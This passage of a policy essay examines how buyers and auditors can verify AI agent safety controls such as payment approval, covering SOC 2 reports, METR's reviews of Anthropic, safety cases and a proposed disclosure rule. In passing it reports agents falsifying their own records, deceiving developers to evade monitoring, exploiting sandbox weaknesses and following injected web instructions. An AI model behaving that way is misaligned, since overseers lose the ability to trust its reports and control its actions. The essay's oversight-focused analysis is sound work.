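The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the events that developers must report, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether SB 53 required a report may depend on how the state interprets the agents'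 small falsifications of their own records.

Many companies that sell agents fall outside both state laws. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, and California uses a similar definition. A company that builds a shopping agent on another firm's model has no duty under either law to publish a framework, even if its agent handles millions of payments.

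SB 53 covers the risks of models that developers use internally, which would include some agents working inside their own laboratories. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, so customers can't use them to check a developer's public claims about its sandboxes and monitoring.

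## Who can check that a claimed control is running?

Customers need more than a developer's word to know whether a claimed control is running, even if the developer is honest. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. It then revised its past assessment of the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had told customers during those months that the classifier was fully working, it would have made a false claim without knowing it.

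### What the two types of SOC 2 report prove

Auditors distinguish a control that is suitably designed from one that operated effectively. A suitably designed control would do its job if it worked as described. A control operated effectively if it worked as described throughout a stated period.

Business customers often request a SOC 2 report before they trust a supplier with their data. In it, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months.

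Suppose a developer asks its auditor to include payment approval. For a Type 1 report dated 1 March, the auditor would read how the payment software is meant to work, inspect its settings and perhaps watch it refuse a charge. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would also obtain a list of the charges in those six months, draw a sample and look for the user's approval before each sampled charge.

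| What happens to payment approval | Type 1, dated 1 March | Type 2, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer switches it off for most of March, starting on the 2nd | Clean | Shows the failure if the sample includes an unapproved charge from March |
| The software checks card charges but not store credit | Clean, unless the auditor asks about other ways to pay | The same |
| A reviewing model misses 5% of bad payments | Clean, if the auditor accepts the design | Probably clean, since most of the sampled payments are harmless |
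| The developer removes it in July | Clean | Clean |

Even a clean Type 2 report offers only what auditors call reasonable assurance. If auditors sample 30 charges and find that all were approved, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. If software treats every charge alike, auditors may test one charge of each kind and then check that nobody changed the software without a review. That is a sensible way to audit a control enforced by code, but it doesn't measure how often a control that relies on a model's judgment misses what it should catch.

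Buyers also need to read the report's scope and assumptions. It may exclude the developer's suppliers, such as the company that provides the underlying model. It may also list controls that customers must operate themselves. If payment approval is optional, a clean report could rest on the assumption that the customer has turned it on.

Most SOC 2 reports cover little of what an agent does, because security is the only mandatory subject. The auditor checks things such as who can log in to the servers and how quickly departing staff lose access. An agent can buy the wrong laptop using a valid login, without any security breach. Companies can choose to include another subject, processing integrity, which covers whether the system's transactions are authorised. ISO 27001, an international security standard, has a similar limit. A certificate shows that the company has a system for managing information-security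 risks, but it doesn't show that the company's agent asks before paying.

Buyers often stop checking once they have a SOC 2 report. Clarence Chio, chief executive of Coverbase, argues that such a report has long implied that a customer has no need to dig deeper. Buyers would do better to check whether the report covers payment approval. If the auditor didn't test it, the report is no evidence for the developer's claim, however good the rest of the developer's security may be.

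### The allegations against Delve

An audit report is also no evidence that a control is running if nobody carried out the audit. In March 2026 an anonymous source accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security credentials, of faking the process. Delve promised to complete in days a process that normally takes six to twelve months. Investors had valued the company at $300 million, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

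DeepDelver alleges in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. The company also allegedly skipped major requirements while telling customers they complied fully. If this is true, the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 does not matter, because the auditors did not properly test the controls on any date.

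Delve denied fabricating audit reports, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations misleading. On 28 March a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. The founders called their accuser a hacker. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, has since cut ties with it, and Delve faces a class action, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Whether Delve faked the audits is still in dispute. Oliver had not verified the claims when writing *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* but found them specific enough to take seriously.

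WeMoral also describes 493 of 494 leaked reports as near-identical, down to the same typo. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because honest auditors also reuse standard wording, and the typo proves only that the reports share a template. DeepDelver alleges, among other things, that the auditors' conclusions existed before the customers had supplied any evidence, which would be much more damaging if true.

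SOC 2 audits are open to this kind of failure because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor and wants a clean report quickly, while the customers who rely on the report have no part in hiring the auditor. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability. An agent developer that advertised "independently audited controls" based on a flawed report would be making a false claim, even if it was also a victim. Buyers can protect themselves a little by looking up the audit firm's licence and checking that the report describes the product they are buying.

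### METR and Anthropic's research speed

AI developers have begun to let outsiders see much more than a SOC 2 auditor normally would. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup is not an agent control, but understating it could delay the extra precautions that Anthropic's safety policy attaches to models that dramatically speed up AI research.

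METR was able to compare the public and private wording of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added in the private version that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

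The public sentence may have been literally true, but a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3, and Anthropic had left out the uncertainty that would have corrected this reading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

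METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with that range. Leaving out Anthropic's admission that it might already have passed 2 was more serious.

Anthropic chose METR and supplied the evidence. Anthropic paid no fee but gave METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied data on training, staffing and AI use. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

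METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know which conclusions they must take on trust.

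METR's lighter review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. The November team had seen far more, even though readers might find its review less reassuring because most of the key evidence was redacted.

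### How independent an invited evaluator can be

Anthropic announced more generous terms in October. It has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto and may redact only narrow, preset categories of information, such as customer data and model designs. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

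Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and its people are too close to the companies. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, arguing that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

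Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August report. That disagreement is some evidence that METR can be candid about a company it depends on for access. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR can't order Anthropic to fix a control it criticises. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should subpoena the unredacted report, which no invited evaluator has the power to do.

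### Attacking the control directly

Evaluators learn more about a control by trying to defeat it than by reading about it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses, also in only three weeks. Such exercises can confirm that a monitor exists and reveal ways around it, but the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure how often the monitor misses what it should catch. Neither exercise covered the controls that customers use.

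Governments test agents too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT's agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Government testers don't need the developer's money, and they may know about threats that a private evaluator doesn't. But US developers have mostly given them access under voluntary agreements. If the government tested a model's ability to hack, a buyer can't assume that it also tested the approval prompt.

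### Proposals for graded audits

An audit system would need to match the strength of an auditor's conclusion to what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance. Auditors should see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs as well as the AI systems. For the higher levels, they would probably also need access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or permission to modify the model.

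According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an auditor with too little access may be able to confirm only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works. That distinction is close to the one between Type 1 and Type 2. Without the alert log, for instance, an auditor can't tell whether staff review every alert.

The access an auditor needs depends on the control. An auditor can probably check a code-enforced payment rule without the model's weights, but must be able to run attacks against a reviewing model to check it. For a planned control, the budget and decision logs matter most.

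Giving auditors deep access is risky because thieves can target them to get a developer's secrets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Challenging a safety case

Auditors can do little with a claim as loose as "our agent is safe". A safety case makes the claim easier to attack by setting out the argument beneath it. For the claim "the agent never charges a card without the user's approval", the developer might argue that:

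- every card charge goes through its payment software
- the software refuses any charge without a recorded approval
- only the user can create that record
- no update reaches customers until the developer has tested these three points again

Each point needs evidence, such as a map of payment routes or test results. An outsider can challenge that evidence, for example by showing that the tests used an old version. An outsider can also find a gap in the argument. All four points could be true even if the user approves a $20 purchase and the agent charges $200, because none of them requires the amounts to match.

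METR raised both kinds of objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questions a staff survey because earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also objects that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

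Anyone who has the text of a safety claim can find flaws in its argument, but testing the evidence requires access to it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, which let METR see what the public version left out. A reviewer also needs staff who will answer questions, the exact version under discussion and the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

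In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for this, arguing that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and training may have taught models only to do well on the tests. This is a strong objection to a safety case for "our agents will never try to escape", but a much weaker one to a safety case for card payments, where each charge either matches an approval or doesn't.

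### Customers, incident reports and whistleblowers

A customer can check some controls in an afternoon. A shopkeeper could give an agent a prepaid card with $20 on it, ask it to buy something cheap, and see whether the purchase still goes through after the shopkeeper declines the approval prompt. The shopkeeper could then repeat the test through a scheduled task, or after telling the agent not to ask for approval. Jason Lemkin could have tested his code freeze by asking Replit's agent to change a harmless file.

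These tests show whether an optional control is on in the customer's own account, which no auditor can do. They are too few to establish a low failure rate, and customers can't test the monitoring inside a developer's laboratory. The tests should use dummy data, because testing a delete command on live records would delete them if the control failed.

Incident reports require even fewer resources, and a single verified one can disprove an absolute claim such as "the agent asks before any payment". A lack of reports proves much less, because someone has to notice a failure before reporting it. Some agents in OpenAI's tests falsified parts of their own records, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly before OpenAI had connected it to its agents.

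Whistleblowers can expose what other checks miss, such as a planned control that executives have quietly cancelled or a monitor that staff switched off to save money. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. An employee who reports that a payment prompt doesn't work would more likely rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reasonable suspicions that an employer is breaking the law. But an insider may see only part of the system or have a grudge, so a tip is best treated as a reason to demand records. Buyers also can't rely on whistleblowers, since nobody knows when one will come forward.

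### How long a result lasts

Agent developers update their products much more often than auditors visit. A company can cover the months since its last SOC 2 report with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the company writes that letter itself and the auditor doesn't check it.

| Check | What it can confirm | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of a code-enforced or optional control, if within the audit's scope | Holds for the audited date only |
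| SOC 2 Type 2 | Operation of such controls, and whether staff follow procedures | Covers the past period; later changes need new evidence |
| Embedded evaluator | Potentially any kind, including progress on a planned control | Can stay current while access continues |
| Outside or government attack test | Weaknesses in code-enforced and model-judged controls | Needs repeating after a change to the model or the control |
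| Safety case | Any kind, if the evidence is good | Holds until an update changes something the argument relies on |
| Customer's test | Whether an optional control is on; obvious failures of an instruction or prompt | Needs repeating, but costs little |
| Incident report | That a control failed, never that it works | Still proves the past failure, but not that the fault remains |
| Whistleblower | That a control is missing, off or cancelled | Needs checking against current records |

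A code-enforced control applies the same rule whichever model is running, so it still guards against accidents when the model changes. For example, a payment check that refuses one model's unapproved charge will refuse the next model's too. But the control may fail if the new model is better at finding flaws. OpenAI's package service failed against agents that could discover its weaknesses, though it may have been adequate for agents that couldn't. An auditor who tested a sandbox with last year's model would therefore need to test it again with this year's, even if the sandbox's code hadn't changed.

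## What should a disclosure rule for agent controls require?

A disclosure rule should make developers publish what enforces a control, where it runs, how often it fails and who has checked it, because these facts determine whether a claim about the control is true. The rule below draws on the evidence and legal models described so far, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. Several organisations have published templates or guidance for documenting AI agents, and a new rule can borrow from them.

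### What existing templates leave out

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft forms for documenting datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) gives the model form eight main fields. Only the field that identifies the model is compulsory, so test results are optional. A default version adds further requirements, but organisations can replace it with their own.

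NIST's draft does not cover whole AI systems because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. It also excludes the classifiers that screen a model's output. A developer could therefore complete the form for the model inside its agent without mentioning payment approval, which depends on the software around the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had urged NIST to include clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST took comments until 16 September and says its next revision may be the last.

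Developers also tend to leave safety fields empty when they can. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, short documents that describe a model. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

Other templates mainly help agents identify one another. Under A2A, an open standard that lets agents from different makers work together, a developer publishes an "agent card" at a predictable web address. The card gives the agent's name, publisher, login methods and a short description, which another agent's language model reads when choosing an agent for a task. The publisher can sign the card cryptographically. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that a signature helps prove who issued the card and that nobody altered it, but not that its claims are true. A signed card could still falsely state that the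 agent always asks before paying.

China published seven national standards for connecting agents in June 2026. They cover architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description, discovery, interaction and tool use (Zhao, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). None is specifically about safety controls. In July, the UN's digital agency, the ITU, announced a focus group to keep agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*).

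The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, comes closer to what a buyer needs. It separates structural and rule-based controls from "prompt-layer" ones, and advises organisations to enforce human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. But the framework gives advice on deploying agents and doesn't provide a form for describing them to buyers. The basic information it recommends giving users covers what the agent can do, what data it can access and what users are responsible for, but not how often the controls fail.

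US agencies have published similar advice for developers. Since an executive order in September 2026, they have written "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists instructions, access limits and automated enforcement as separate measures, and tells developers to test controls before using them. NIST is also planning sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but by late October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered an outline only for predictive AI.

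Researchers have proposed their own disclosure forms. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners ask for an agent card that works like a nutrition label and includes the agent's tools, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has only the access it needs. *Policy Cards* (2025) argues that existing cards describe how developers trained or tested a system but not how it must behave in use, and proposes adding rules for that behavior in a form software can read. A buyer would still need to know whether anything outside the agent enforces those rules.

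The AI Agent Index has the most useful fields for a disclosure rule, including approval requirements, stop buttons, guardrails and sandboxing. However, its researchers fill them in from public documents, and the entries average 14 words, according to Staufer and colleagues. An entry of that length has room to mention an approval step, but not to explain which modes it covers and how the developer tested it.

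### The nine fields of a control statement

Under the proposed rule, a developer would publish a control statement for each control, with nine fields.

| Field | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The harmful action that the control should stop, limit or reveal |
| Kind of control | Code-enforced, model-judged or instruction, and whether it is optional or planned |
| Products and modes covered | The versions, plans and modes that have the control, and those that don't |
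| Default setting | Whether the control is on when a new customer starts, in each plan |
| Who can turn it off | Users, administrators, the developer's staff or the agent itself |
| Measured failure rate | Failures, false alarms and number of tests, with the conditions, version and date |
| Known gaps | Ways around the control, and serious risks that nobody has tested |
| Who checked it | Who ran the tests, who paid them and what they had access to |
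| Change history | Dated changes, corrections and missed deadlines |

A developer would have to publish a statement for every control it advertises. It would also have to publish one for each of four kinds of action, even if it advertises no control for them: spending money, deleting data, sending private data to outsiders and running commands on a computer. A developer with no control for one of these would have to write "none" rather than leave the entry blank, so that buyers could tell a missing control from an undisclosed one.

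These four kinds of action can do serious damage and are often hard to undo. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, sorts requests to its IT agent in a similar way. It scores each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resets passwords without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval to correct faulty connections between systems, and may not change security settings.

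If a control has several steps, the developer should classify it by the step that decides whether to stop the action. Suppose software pauses the agent before every payment and then uses a model to decide whether the user has approved. This control is model-judged because the model can decide wrongly, even though the pause always happens.

The developer fills in the failure-rate field by listing the tested routes for a code-enforced control, or by giving the counts for a model-judged control or an instruction. NIST has drafted practices for running automated benchmark tests on language models and agents, and these could give developers a common way to report test conditions. An approval step also needs a trial with real users. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, and a developer could publish both figures.

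Developers should publish each statement in a version for people and a version for software, as NIST's draft recommends for models. A purchasing department could then compare the default settings of 30 agents in seconds. A cryptographic signature, like the one on an A2A card, and a reliable timestamp would help settle disputes about what the developer had claimed and when, though they couldn't prove that the claim was true.

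### Wording rules

Most buyers will read the sales page instead of the statement, so the rule also has to cover the words developers use there.

| Kind of control | Required wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code-enforced | "Blocks" or "refuses", followed by exactly what | "Our software blocks the agent from deleting files outside the project folder" |
| Model-judged | The measured rate and number of tests | "A model checks web pages for hidden instructions. It caught 930 of 1,000 in our November tests." |
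| Instruction | "Is told to" | "The agent is told to ask before it sends an email. No software stops it if it doesn't." |
| Optional | "Can be turned on", with the default | "A spending limit can be turned on in Settings. It is off by default." |
| Planned | A date, an owner and a measure of progress | "We plan to cover scheduled tasks by 30 June 2027. Our head of payments is responsible. We have finished three of eight payment routes." |

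The rule should require developers to state exactly what a control blocks. If a control checks only card charges, the developer may write that it "blocks unapproved card charges" but not that it "blocks unapproved spending", since the agent might also be able to spend store credit.

Some controls need wording from two rows. For example, a developer would say that an optional filter that relies on a model "can be turned on, and caught 930 of 1,000 test attacks". If the developer left out the rate, customers who turned the filter on might assume it catches every attack.

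The developer can identify the owner of a planned control by job title, so it doesn't have to expose an employee to public blame. It should measure progress by counting finished work. A buyer learns more from "three of eight payment routes" than from "development is well advanced", and anyone can compare that count with the figure three months later.

### Payment approval, written out in full

The entry below is for an invented shopping agent. It can buy from partner shops through the developer's own checkout, or use a browser to buy from any other website.

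| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop the agent from spending a customer's money unless the customer has approved the shop and the amount |
| Kind of control | Our checkout: code-enforced. The payment software refuses a card charge unless the shop and amount match a recorded approval. Browser: model-judged. A second model looks for payment pages and pauses the agent. |
| Products and modes covered | Version 4.2 on all plans. Scheduled tasks have the control at our checkout but not in the browser. |
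| Default setting | On for all plans |
| Who can turn it off | Customers can let the agent spend up to $50 per purchase without asking. This limit starts at zero. On business plans, only an administrator can change it. The agent cannot. |
| Measured failure rate | Our checkout, 10 November 2026: we tried all six routes to a card charge, and the software refused every unapproved charge. Browser, 10–12 November 2026: in one test purchase at each of 1,000 randomly chosen shops, the agent paid without asking 20 times (2%; likely range 1–3%). It paused unnecessarily on 31 of 1,000 other pages. Hostile websites: in 40 hours, testers found three ways to make the agent pay without asking. Customers: we showed 200 paid testers one prompt with the wrong amount, and 90 approved it. |
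| Known gaps | The control does not cover store credit, loyalty points or free trials that become paid subscriptions. |
| Who checked it | A security firm that we chose and paid tested the hostile websites and repeated the checkout tests. Nobody outside the company has checked the other results. |
| Change history | 9 November 2026: we replaced the browser's reviewing model and then repeated all tests. 20 November 2026: we added loyalty points to the known gaps after a customer's report. |

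The entry shows that a marketing summary such as "Our agent always asks before it spends your money" would be false. The agent can spend loyalty points without asking, and during scheduled tasks it can also spend money in the browser without asking. Even in an ordinary browser session, it failed to ask in 2% of test purchases.

The marketing claim also hides the weakness that might matter most to a careful customer. The software worked every time at the developer's checkout, but 45% of testers there approved the wrong amount. A customer who knows this might read the prompts more carefully or use a prepaid card.

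The developer could still write something short and accurate for its sales page:

> At our checkout, our software blocks card charges you haven't approved, unless you set a spending limit. On other websites, the agent asked before 98% of 1,000 test purchases. It can buy there without asking during scheduled tasks, and can spend store credit and loyalty points without asking.

This is about 50 words and can link to the full entry for the rest. It is less attractive than the marketing line, but a shopkeeper could use it to decide not to schedule any browser purchases.

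### When the developer has to correct or update a statement

The time limits below are judgments about what is reasonable, since no evidence shows exactly how many days a developer needs.

A developer that learns one of its claims is false should correct it within two working days everywhere it appears, and tell affected customers directly. It should keep a list of every page, video and app-store entry that contains the claim, so that it doesn't repeat Mercer's mistake of overlooking one.

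The developer should say in the correction when the statement became false. If a payment check stopped working in March and the developer noticed in August, customers need to review five months of purchases. They wouldn't know that from a notice that reads "we have fixed a problem with payment approval".

Before weakening a control, for example by turning it off by default, a developer should update the statement. Updates about improvements are less urgent, and ten working days would be enough. A developer that replaces the underlying model should repeat the tests or mark the old failure rate "not tested on the current version".

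Failures in use should also trigger an update. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Developers could use both definitions to decide when to review a control statement.

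However, the agencies don't count actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection as uninstructed, so the definition doesn't cover an agent that sends out a customer's address book because of instructions on a hostile web page. That distinction may help investigators find the cause, but the customer's data is exposed either way, so the duty to update should cover attacks as well.

The developer may need time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. It could withhold the method of attack, but should tell customers at once that the control is unreliable in the affected mode, so that they can stop using that mode.

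### A narrow protection for honest plans

Developers may hesitate to give a date for a planned control if they could face a lawsuit for missing it. The rule should therefore include a safe harbor. If a developer meets five conditions, no regulator or customer could treat its plan as deceptive merely because the control arrived late or never arrived:

- It labels the statement as a plan and gives the date, owner and measure of progress.
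- It had reasonable grounds for the plan and recorded them before publishing.
- It names the main obstacles it knows about.
- It says what protects customers in the meantime.
- It corrects the statement within ten working days if it delays or cancels the plan.

The requirement for reasonable grounds comes from Australian law, and the one for specific obstacles comes from the US safe harbor from investor lawsuits. Unlike the US rule, this protection would cover private start-ups but not executives who are sincere but careless. Unlike the EU's rule on environmental claims, it would let a developer keep its detailed plan confidential. To prevent abuse, a regulator could demand the record at any time, so customers wouldn't have to spend years in court to find out whether it exists.

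The protection would never cover a statement about the present. Suppose a developer writes: "We plan to cover scheduled tasks by 30 June 2027. Three of eight payment routes are finished, and we are on track." If a card company changes its systems in May and delays the work, the developer is protected. If only one route was finished when the developer published this, it isn't protected against a claim over the false number, even if it later meets the deadline. The same applies if the work wasn't on track that day.

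Nor would the protection override a contract. A customer who negotiated a refund if the control was late would still receive it.

### A control that changes every week

NIST's draft says that documentation presented as current should match the latest version of a model, but also that more detailed documents are harder to keep up to date. If an agent developer changed its reviewing model every Monday and staff updated all nine fields by hand, its statement would soon be false.

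Software could update most of the fields that change often. The system that releases a new version already has the version number, default settings and modes, and can copy them into the statement. It can also run the tests. At a dollar each, 1,000 test purchases a week would cost about $52,000 a year, a small expense for a large developer. A small developer could run 300 tests a week for $300 and publish a less precise rate.

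Weekly results also vary by chance. If the true failure rate stays at 2%, most runs of 1,000 tests produce between about 12 and 29 failures. A rise from 20 to 26 is therefore weak evidence that the control has become worse, but 45 failures would be strong evidence. The developer should publish the latest result each week and not choose the best one.

The developer should also compare each result with both last week's and the advertised rate. Otherwise the rate could worsen from 2% to 6% over several months without any single change looking important. IMDA's framework warns that small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems, so developers shouldn't skip the tests because they consider an update minor.

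### A control that depends on the platform and the customer

Many companies build agents on another firm's platform. Suppose a furniture shop uses one to build an agent that handles complaints and can charge customers' stored cards for replacement parts. The platform turns on approval by default, but the shop turns it off. The platform's claim that approval is on by default is still true, but if the shop repeated it on its website, it would be false of the shop's agent.

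Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or can see the other's contribution. The platform can't foresee every use, and its customer can't inspect the model. IMDA likewise treats platform providers and final application developers as separate parties when assigning responsibilities.

Each company should publish a statement about the parts of the agent it controls. The platform would say which rules its software always applies, which ones customers can turn off, and what customers have to set up themselves. The shop would describe the finished agent, including any settings it changed. It could rely on the platform's test results only if its agent used the version and settings the platform had tested. The platform would also have to warn the shop before changing a control, so the shop could keep its statement accurate.

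The platform may also know how customers use the control, which no single customer knows. It could publish, for example, that 40% of active agents run with approval turned off. Buyers would then know that "on by default" describes only each agent's initial setting.

### A model that does better than a code rule

The wording rules allow the word "blocks" only for controls that code enforces, which might lead buyers to choose a badly designed code rule over a good model. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 unapproved purchases, 600 by card and 400 with store credit.

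| Control | Unapproved purchases that go through |
|---|---|
| Code rule that covers only card charges | 400 |
| Reviewing model that covers both and misses 4% | 40 |
| Both together, if the model misses 4% of store-credit purchases too | 16 |
| Code rule that covers both | 0 |

The first developer can truthfully say "our software blocks unapproved card charges", while the second has to admit that its model misses 4%. A buyer who compares the two statements may choose the first control, even though it lets through ten times as many purchases.

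The rule should therefore require an overall result whenever a developer uses a control to support a broader claim. If the first developer advertises "protection against unapproved purchases", it would have to state how many of the 1,000 got through by any route. Such comparisons matter in practice. In Anthropic's study, the reviewing model caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

The kind of control is still worth disclosing because it affects what happens under attack and how the developer can improve the control. An attacker who discovers that the code rule ignores store credit can use store credit to get every purchase through, while an attacker facing the reviewing model has to search for purchases it will miss. But the developer with the code rule can fix it by adding store credit, while the developer with the reviewing model may never get its miss rate to zero.

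### Standards, contracts and regulation

The proposal could reach developers in three ways.

| | Voluntary standard | Purchase contract | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Buyers whose suppliers adopt it | Buyers with enough bargaining power | All buyers, including consumers |
| If a statement is false | The developer can't honestly claim to follow the standard | Refund, damages or a right to leave | Orders or penalties |
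| Can it make a developer finish a planned control? | No | Yes, if the contract says so | Only if the law says so |
| Can it create the safe harbor? | No | Only between the two parties | Yes |
| Likely speed | Slow | With the next contract | Slow for a law, faster for official guidance |

A voluntary standard is the best place to agree on the nine fields, because companies in many countries could use the same form. NIST's draft allows anyone to write a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory. A control statement could become such a profile, but only if the draft's scope grew beyond datasets and models. NIST plans to submit the final text to a US committee, which may propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. NIST would then be at most one of many members deciding what the standard covers, so anyone who wanted to add agent controls would have to persuade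 the other members too.

Adopting such a standard would be optional, but the FTC could treat a false claim of conformity as deceptive. Under NIST's draft, a claim of conformity is valid only if the document meets the requirements, so a developer that advertised a nonconforming control statement as conforming would be making a false factual claim.

Sector groups might move faster than an international committee. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's AI centre planned meetings with the finance, healthcare and education sectors about the difficulties of deploying agents. Banks and hospitals already ask suppliers detailed security questions and could add the nine fields to their questionnaires.

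A large buyer can act on its own by attaching the control statement to its contract and requiring the developer to guarantee its accuracy. The contract can also require notice of changes, allow the buyer to test the agent, and provide a refund if a planned control is late. This is the only one of the three routes that could make a particular developer finish a planned control without a new law. But a shopkeeper who pays $20 a month has to accept the developer's standard terms. If large buyers all asked for the same nine fields, developers would have little reason to keep the answers private.

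Customers who can't negotiate probably need regulation to protect them. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in the Index that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that Singapore's framework is also voluntary, but that organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

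In the United States, the FTC could begin without a new law by publishing a guide to claims about agents, similar to its Green Guides. For instance, if the FTC had evidence that buyers take "blocks" to mean that something outside the model stops the action, it could say so in the guide. The guide wouldn't be binding, and it couldn't protect a company from a lawsuit by a state or a customer over an honest plan. A legislature would have to create that protection, and could make the control statement compulsory in the same law.

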